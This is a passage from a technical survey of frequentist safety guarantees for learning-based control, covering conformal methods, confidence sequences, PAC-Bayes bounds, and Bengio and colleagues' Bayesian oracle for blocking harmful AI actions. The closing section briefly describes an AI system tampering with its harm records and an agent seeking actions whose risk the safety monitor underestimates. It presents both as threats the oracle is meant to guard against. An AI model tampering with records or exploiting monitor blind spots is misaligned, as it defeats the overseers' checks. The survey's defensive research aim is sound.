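Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, make this correction for general losses. They start from conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from errors to any loss with a known maximum $B$. They sort the calibration losses $\ell_{(1)},\dots,\ell_{(n)}$, set $\ell_{(n+1)}=B$, and define

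$$L^+=\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}U_i\,\ell_{(i)},\qquad (U_1,\dots,U_{n+1})\sim\text{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1).$$

The $U_i$ are the unknown shares of future cases that fall between successive observed losses. Their distribution is the same for every continuous loss distribution, so the method needs no prior over loss distributions. Within each gap, the formula assumes the worst loss that the data allow. Conformal risk control requires only the average of $L^+$ to be within the limit, while Snell and Griffiths require a 95 percent probability that $L^+$ itself is within it.

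They tested this on a task where a program has to list the objects in a photograph without missing too many. Each of 10,000 trials used 1,000 calibration images.

| Method | Trials over the risk limit | Average number of labels listed |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Hoeffding bound | 0% | 3.57 |
| Snell and Griffiths | 5.11% | 3.04 |

Conformal risk control met its guarantee, which applies to the average over trials. A user with a single calibration set would probably prefer the third method, which exceeded the limit in about 5 percent of trials, the permitted rate. In an artificial test with only ten calibration points, the third method exceeded the limit in 0.11 percent of trials, compared with 20.92 percent for conformal risk control. The third method's rate was far below the permitted 5 percent, so it can also be very conservative.

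The bound's advantage over Hoeffding has little to do with Bayesian inference. If every loss is 0 or 1 and $k$ of the $n$ losses are 1, then $L^+$ follows a $\text{Beta}(k+1,\,n-k)$ distribution, and the 95 percent bound is exactly the frequentist Clopper-Pearson bound.

### A limit on the share of unsafe trials

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, replace SafeOpt's goal of avoiding every unsafe trial with a limit on the share of unsafe trials, so they need no norm limit. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, adjusts the scaling factor during the search. After each flight it updates a running excess

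$$e_{t+1}=e_t+\eta\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha_0),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an unsafe flight and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ is a step size, and $\alpha_0$ is an internal target slightly stricter than the real limit $\alpha$. The scaling factor rises with the excess. At an excess of zero or less it is zero, so the drone trusts the posterior mean. At 0.5 it is 0.67, and from 1 upwards it is infinite, which leaves only gains that the engineer already knows to be safe.

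Suppose the limit is 10 percent over 50 flights, $\eta$ is 2 and the excess starts at zero. The paper's formula gives an internal target of 7.1 percent. A crash on the first flight raises the excess to 1.86. The drone then uses only gains known to be safe for about seven flights before it may explore again.

With noiseless safety feedback after every flight, this mechanism keeps the number of unsafe flights at or below five, whatever the clearance function looks like. The proof assumes that at least one gain is certain to be safe, but it doesn't assume exchangeability or a correct GP. If the feedback is noisy, the algorithm also counts a flight as unsafe when its measured clearance is above the threshold by less than a set margin. The limit of five then holds with a chosen probability if the noise is independent and the engineer knows an upper bound on its tails. For 25 flights, normally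 distributed noise and 90 percent confidence, the margin is about 2.6 noise standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on artificial functions. With a wrong kernel setting and a 30 percent limit on unsafe trials, SAFE-BOCP stayed within the limit and reached 97.5 percent of the best possible value after 20 trials. SafeOpt reached 94.5 percent after 25 trials, more than 30 percent of which were unsafe. With the right kernel and a large enough norm limit, SafeOpt had no unsafe trials and reached about 83 percent of the best value in 20 trials, against 84.5 percent for SAFE-BOCP with a 10 percent limit. SafeOpt is clearly preferable in that case if violations do serious harm.

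The real-data tests included film recommendations, where "unsafe" meant a rating below 4 out of 5. Users can tolerate a few bad films, but a drone's owner may not accept five crashes in 50 flights. The method also cannot simply use a much stricter limit. With a limit of 1 percent over 50 flights, the formula gives a negative internal target, which the proof does not cover, and a single crash would exceed the limit.

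### States, policies and rare events

Coverage averaged over inputs can be correct even when the band fails in a dangerous state. Suppose 95 percent of calibration flights are in calm air and 5 percent in gusts. A band that holds on every calm flight and fails on every gusty one has 95 percent coverage, but a controller that relies on the band at each step needs it to hold in gusts too. Calibrating separately for gusty flights would help, but only one flight in 20 provides data for it, and the engineer has to know in advance which conditions matter.

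A controller can also change the data on which its certificate depends. If engineers calibrate a band on flights with the old controller and use it to choose a new one, the new flights are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. The choice makes this worse because it favours controllers for which the band is too optimistic. Capone and colleagues met a related problem when they used their calibrated GP to search for the maximum of a function. They did not recalibrate after each new measurement, and they acknowledge that their theorem does not cover this use. Engineers can restore exchangeability by fixing the new controller and collecting new calibration flights with it, but the drone then has to fly with that controller before the controller is certified.

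Very low error rates require a large calibration set. Split conformal prediction gives a finite bound only if $n$ is at least $1/\alpha-1$, which means 99 flights for a 1 percent error rate and 9,999 for 0.01 percent. At these minimum sizes, the worst calibration error alone determines the bound. If the engineer wants 95 percent confidence that the bound's own error rate is at most 1 percent, the minimum rises to 299 flights, the same number of violation-free flights that Clopper-Pearson needs to certify a 1 percent violation rate. Certifying that level with fewer flights requires further assumptions about the system or a guarantee that needs no calibration data.

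## Using a prior inside a frequentist guarantee

The methods in this section let an engineer use a good prior to tighten the bound. A bad prior loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The engineer has to fix the prior before seeing the data, and the other assumptions, such as independent flights, still have to hold.

### The prior-to-posterior ratio

The simplest of these methods needs only an ordinary Bayesian calculation. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, start with any prior $\pi_0$ and compute the posterior $\pi_t$ after $t$ observations. Instead of reading a quantile off the posterior, they keep every value of $\theta$ for which

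$$\frac{\pi_0(\theta)}{\pi_t(\theta)} < \frac{1}{\delta}.$$

At 95 percent confidence, a collision rate drops out only if the flights have reduced its density to a twentieth of its starting value or less. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio equals

$$R_t(\theta) = \frac{m(D_t)}{p(D_t\mid\theta)},\qquad m(D_t)=\int p(D_t\mid\theta')\,\pi_0(\theta')\,d\theta'.$$

The numerator is the probability of the record averaged over the prior. The denominator is its probability if the collision rate is $\theta$.

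The proof of coverage takes a few lines. Let $\theta^*$ be the true rate, and let $m(y\mid D_t)$ be the probability that the Bayesian model gives to the next outcome $y$. The next flight multiplies the ratio at $\theta^*$ by $m(y\mid D_t)/p(y\mid\theta^*)$. The average of this factor over the possible outcomes is

$$\sum_y p(y\mid\theta^*)\,\frac{m(y\mid D_t)}{p(y\mid\theta^*)}=\sum_y m(y\mid D_t)=1.$$

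The ratio at the true rate therefore starts at 1 and, on average, never changes, which makes it a martingale. Ville's inequality (1939) states that a nonnegative martingale starting at 1 has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. So the probability that the true rate ever drops out of the set during the test is at most $\delta$.

A gambler in a fair game faces the same limit, with at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. A prior amounts to a strategy for betting against each candidate rate. A good strategy makes money quickly when the candidate rate is false, but no strategy has a positive expected profit when the rate is true.

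### Limits for 100 flights

After 100 flights without a collision, a uniform prior gives the posterior density $101(1-\theta)^{100}$. The set contains every collision rate $\theta$ with $(1-\theta)^{100} > 1/2020$, so its upper limit is 7.3 percent. The table shows the limits at 95 percent confidence for this and other priors, and the number of collision-free flights needed to certify a limit of 1 percent.

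| Prior | 0 collisions in 100 | 2 collisions in 100 | Clean flights for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 7.3% | 11.3% | 984 |
| Beta(1, 99), mean 1% | 3.6% | 8.4% | 473 |
| Beta(1, 999), mean 0.1% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 327 |
| Beta(1, 99999), mean 0.001% | 2.95% | 20.2% | 299 |
| Clopper-Pearson, one planned test | 2.95% | 6.2% | 299 |

The third row uses the manufacturer's misleading prior. After two collisions, the credible bound with this prior missed the true rate of 2 percent, but the ratio set, which runs from 0.03 to 11.6 percent, contains it. This set is barely wider than the one from the uniform prior because both priors gave exactly two collisions a similarly low probability, 0.75 percent under the manufacturer's prior and 0.99 percent under the uniform one. An even more confident prior gives this record a much lower probability, which raises the upper limit to 20.2 percent.

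For a clean record, no prior can bring the limit below the Clopper-Pearson bound. The average probability $m(D_t)$ cannot exceed 1, so every rate with $(1-\theta)^{100} > 0.05$ stays in the set. A confident prior gives a limit very close to that bound.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a uniform prior for users who have no idea what the true value is, but add that a riskier prior has a relatively small downside. The results in the table support using a fairly confident prior for a safety test, because it reduces the number of clean flights needed from 984 to 327 and leaves the limit after two collisions almost the same.

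With the uniform prior and no observed failures, the set has a posterior probability of 99.95 percent, so it is wider than a 95 percent credible region. Much of the extra width is needed so that the tester can look at the results at any time.

### Stopping at any time

Suppose an operator's limit on the collision rate is 2 percent and the drone's true rate is exactly 2 percent. The tester recomputes the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson bound after every flight and stops as soon as it falls below the limit. This happens after 149 flights with no collisions, 236 with one, or 313 with two. The drone has a 9.3 percent chance of passing at one of these three points, although each bound on its own has at most a 5 percent chance of error. If the tester continues indefinitely, the drone is certain to pass eventually.

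The ratio set has no such problem, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability of an error at any point in the test. The tester may stop after a lucky run, continue after an unlucky one, or change the plan halfway through. Statisticians call a sequence of sets with this property a confidence sequence.

Model checkers need this property because many of them stop once an interval is narrow enough. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares several ways to obtain it. Dividing the permitted error among all future steps works, but the interval then narrows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log t/t}$, which is slower than the best possible rate of $\sqrt{\log\log t/t}$. Some confidence sequences based on betting are slow to compute because each update reprocesses the whole history. The paper uses likelihood ratios that take little computation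 to update.

Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, show that the ratio set also remains valid when it is computed approximately. For complex models, the average $m(D_t)$ often can't be calculated exactly. Variational inference, a standard approximation, never gives a value above the true average. Using that value in place of $m(D_t)$ can only lower the ratios, so the set can only grow. An approximate posterior may make an ordinary credible bound too low, whereas here the approximation only makes the bound looser.

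The guarantee also holds when the prior rules out the true rate, if the tester computes $R_t$ from the likelihoods instead of dividing zero by zero. If the manufacturer's prior is uniform between 0 and 1 percent and the true rate is 2 percent, the ratio set still contains the true rate with the stated confidence. But the set eventually stops shrinking, with its upper limit near 3.5 percent, because every rate that fits the data at least as well as 1 percent stays in the set.

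Choosing the prior after seeing the flights does invalidate the set, because it can make $m(D_t)$ too large and exclude rates that should remain. A wrong likelihood also invalidates it. For example, if flights on the same day share the weather but the likelihood treats them as independent, the ratio at the true rate is no longer a martingale.

### Where the log-determinant comes from

The same calculation explains the log-determinant in the frequentist bound for Gaussian processes. Suppose the measurement noise is normal with variance $\lambda$. If $\mathbf f$ contains the true clearances at the gains flown so far, the measurements $\mathbf y_t$ have mean $\mathbf f$ and covariance $\lambda I$. Averaged over the GP prior, they have mean zero and covariance $K_t+\lambda I$. Dividing the two densities and taking logarithms gives

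$$2\ln R_t = \frac{\lVert \mathbf y_t-\mathbf f\rVert^2}{\lambda} - \mathbf y_t^{\mathsf T}(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf y_t - \ln\det\!\Big(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\Big).$$

Ville's inequality keeps this quantity below $2\ln(1/\delta)$ at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. The log-determinant comes from the normalising constants of the two normal distributions. It grows as the learner explores, because the prior spreads its probability over more possible results.

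This inequality limits the function only at gains the drone has flown. To obtain a band at every gain, the engineer still needs the norm limit $B$. Adding $\lVert f\rVert_k^2\le B^2$ and completing the square gives the scaling factor

$$\beta_t=\sqrt{B^2+\ln\det\!\Big(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\Big)+2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

Abbasi-Yadkori's formula uses the same three quantities but adds $B$ to the square root of the other two. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (Flynn and Reeb, 2024) traces the difference to one step in the older proof, which uses the triangle inequality to separate the norm from the noise. With a norm limit of 10 and 1 percent error, the newer formula lowers the factor from 14.3 to 10.9 after 100 measurements at one gain, and from 31.7 to 23.9 for 100 unrelated gains. The Bayesian factor that holds at every step was 6.5, so the better proof removes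 only part of the gap.

Abbasi-Yadkori's proof also averages over a Gaussian prior, but it applies the average to the accumulated noise instead of the likelihood. This is called the method of mixtures. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, wrote that it fails in infinitely many dimensions, and used a more complicated argument. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, show that the simpler method does work, by applying it to finitely many components of the function and then letting the number of components grow.

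Newer work tries to extend these bounds to neural networks. Oliveira (2026), in *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization*, embeds a network's possible outputs in an RKHS and derives confidence bounds there. The main theorem covers a search over finitely many inputs and assumes that some setting of the network reproduces the true function. It guarantees that the search approaches the best input, but it does not guarantee that the trials along the way are safe.

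### Gaussian processes with the wrong prior

*Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (Neiswanger and Ramdas, 2020) applies the ratio to whole functions. The method assumes normal noise with known variance, but it doesn't assume that the function comes from the Gaussian process prior. The user also has to specify a class of permitted functions, for example by limiting their norm or slope.

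In the main simulation, the true function came from a GP with a length scale of 1, while the working prior had a length scale of 3. After three measurements, the ordinary 95 percent posterior band was narrow and wrong, and it was still wrong after 60. The ratio band was very wide at first and tightened as measurements accumulated. The bands were also used in an algorithm that searches for a function's minimum. Under a wrong prior, the algorithm stopped making progress with the ordinary band, and the ratio band reduced this problem. Under a correct prior, the algorithm reached the minimum with either band, but sooner with the ordinary one.

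The band in these plots differs slightly from the one in the proof. To make the computation stable, Neiswanger and Ramdas widen the prior slightly in the ratio's numerator, which restricts how irregular the function can be. When this adjustment is zero, the full guarantee holds, but the function can be arbitrarily irregular and the bands very wide. As the adjustment grows without limit, the band approaches the ordinary posterior band. They set it to 0.01 because that seemed reasonable, and leave open how to choose it automatically.

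Another test used the wrong noise level in the likelihood. The band still held when the true noise was half as large as assumed, but it began to fail when the noise was twice as large as assumed. The proposed remedy is to raise the ratio to a power below 1. With a power of 0.75, the rule $R_t^{0.75}<20$ is the same as $R_t<54$, which is an ordinary ratio set at 98.2 percent confidence. The extra margin helped in the simulation, but it gives no guarantee when the size of the noise is unknown.

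An allowance for a wrong prior can also appear explicitly in the bound. Yu, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation*, study GP priors that a language model writes from documents and earlier data. They bound the average regret, which is how far each trial falls short of the best possible value. For a wrong belief, the bound grows by

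$$\Delta_{\max}\sqrt{\bar\kappa},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible regret and $\bar\kappa$ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the GP's belief from the correct one. A divergence of 0.04 adds a fifth of the largest possible regret. The formula describes how errors in the prior carry over to performance, but nobody can compute $\bar\kappa$ without knowing the correct belief. It also limits regret, not the number of unsafe trials.

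### A prior over policies

The prior can also describe policies instead of the unknown system. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, train a robot on $N$ example environments, such as rooms with different obstacles, and bound its average cost in new ones. They assume that the new environments come from the same distribution as the examples and that each run costs between 0 and 1. Before seeing the examples, the engineer chooses a distribution $P_0$ over policies. After training, the robot draws its policy from a new distribution $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every possible choice of $P$ satisfies

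$$C(P)\ \le\ \hat C(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

$C(P)$ is the true average cost, $\hat C(P)$ is the average cost on the examples, and $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert P_0)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the policies from the prior. $P$ need not be a Bayesian posterior. The training algorithm looks for the $P$ that minimizes the right-hand side.

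The prior has only a modest effect on the bound. Suppose there are 1,000 environments, the confidence level is 99 percent, and training ends with a single policy. If the prior was uniform over 50 policies, the divergence is $\ln 50$, or 3.9, and the margin is 8.0 percentage points. If the prior had put all its weight on that policy, the margin would be 6.6 points. If it had given that policy a probability of one in a million, the margin would be 10.6 points. A union bound over 50 policies would add the same $\ln 50$ term.

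Majumdar and colleagues report a tighter version of the bound that replaces the square root with an exact calculation. The table compares their 99 percent guarantees with measured performance.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, 50 policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Wheeled robot, 50 policies | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Wheeled robot, 50 policies | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
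| Wheeled robot, continuous policies | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Robot arm grasping objects, neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Small drone, 100 policies | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

For the robot arm, the prior favoured grasping an object near its centre, a sensible but unproven choice. Training with the PAC-Bayes penalty also improved the policy itself. Without the penalty, the same network succeeded on about 78 percent of new objects.

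The guarantees are close to the measured figures when there are many environments, but much of that accuracy is possible without a prior. Suppose an engineer chose the wheeled robot's policy using 500 environments, and it then failed in 44 of 500 others (8.8 percent). The 99 percent Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate would be 12.2 percent, almost the same as the 12.1 percent that PAC-Bayes guarantees with 1,000 environments. PAC-Bayes has the advantage that it can use every environment for both training and certification.

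The drone's guarantee covers simulated environments, but the 20 test flights took place in a real netted area. Two failures in 20 flights give a 95 percent upper bound of 28 percent on the real failure rate, so these flights are consistent with the guarantee but do little to confirm it.

Majumdar and colleagues also certify an allowance for changed conditions. If the new environments differ from the training environments by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most $\mathcal B$, the bound becomes

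$$\mathcal B+\ln\left(\hat C_e(P)+(e-1)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}\right),$$

where $\hat C_e(P)$ is the average of $e^{\text{cost}}$ on the examples. They tested this by training the wheeled robot among mostly small obstacles and then making large ones more common, a change with a divergence of 0.082. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3 percent and the measured rate 91.8 percent. Training directly on the new conditions would have guaranteed 89.0 percent. The allowance therefore costs nearly nine points, and extra data from the old conditions cannot remove it.

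The guarantee covers every change within the limit $\mathcal B$, not just the one they tested. But they could calculate the divergence only because they had defined both obstacle distributions themselves. An engineer who moves a drone from calm air to strong wind can't calculate it and has to guess $\mathcal B$, much as a SafeOpt user has to guess the norm.

### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar argument to decide whether an AI system may take a particular action. The method assigns a prior probability to each theory in a list of theories about the world and updates those probabilities as observations arrive. Each theory gives a probability that the action will cause harm. The aim is to bound that probability under the true theory, which is unknown.

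The starting point is again Ville's inequality. If the true theory $i^*$ has prior probability $P(i^*)$, its posterior probability never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$ at any time, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The method then has three steps:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior probability is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it.
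3. Block the action if any of the remaining theories gives a probability of harm above the permitted limit.

If $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$, the true theory stays on the list throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$. In that case, the highest probability of harm that any theory on the list assigns to an action is an upper bound on the true probability. This holds for every action at every time, even if the observations depend on each other.

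In the workshop example from the beginning, 5 percent of drones have a hidden flaw. For the bound to hold for flawed drones with 95 percent confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below $0.05\times0.05$, or 0.25 percent. After three clean flights, the posterior probability of a flaw is about 2 percent, so the flawed theory stays on the list and the bound on the collision rate is still 30 percent. The bound falls to 1 percent after nine clean flights. A flawed drone completes nine clean flights only 4 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the three flights that the credible bound required.

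The guarantee requires the prior to give the true theory some weight, and the user needs a lower limit on that weight to set $\alpha$. This is easy with two theories, but with a million equally likely theories, $\alpha$ would have to be below one in 20 million, and almost any theory that predicts harm could stay on the list. The ratio rule avoids this problem by comparing each theory's posterior probability with its prior probability, so the user does not need to know $P(i^*)$. But with infinitely many theories, the rule may keep infinitely many, including some that fit the data and predict harm from every action.

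Bengio and colleagues tested their method in a simulated game. At each of up to 25 steps, an agent chooses one of ten options and earns a random reward, but the game explodes if any reward is too high. The true rewards depend on one of 1,024 equally likely settings. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each safety rule. With a very small $\alpha$, the rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it seldom blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed much like the ordinary posterior average, with sometimes more explosions and sometimes fewer.

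At 95 percent confidence, the proof requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005 in this game, so the guarantee applies only where the rule is extremely cautious. Much of that caution comes from evaluating every action under the worst theory on the list. The risk permitted for each action also accumulates over a game, as it did on the slippery bridge. If every action had a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, 93 percent of full-length games would end in an explosion.

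The method can help when the records of harm might be wrong. Suppose one theory predicts harm itself and another predicts only whether the system records harm. While the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, so both stay on the list if $\alpha$ is small enough. If the harm theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system can block the first attempt to tamper.

Bengio and colleagues do not yet have a practical version for large AI systems. Such a version would need a neural network to estimate the posterior and search for the most cautious plausible theory, and the proof does not allow for errors in either step. They also ask how to prevent an agent from finding actions whose risk the network underestimates.
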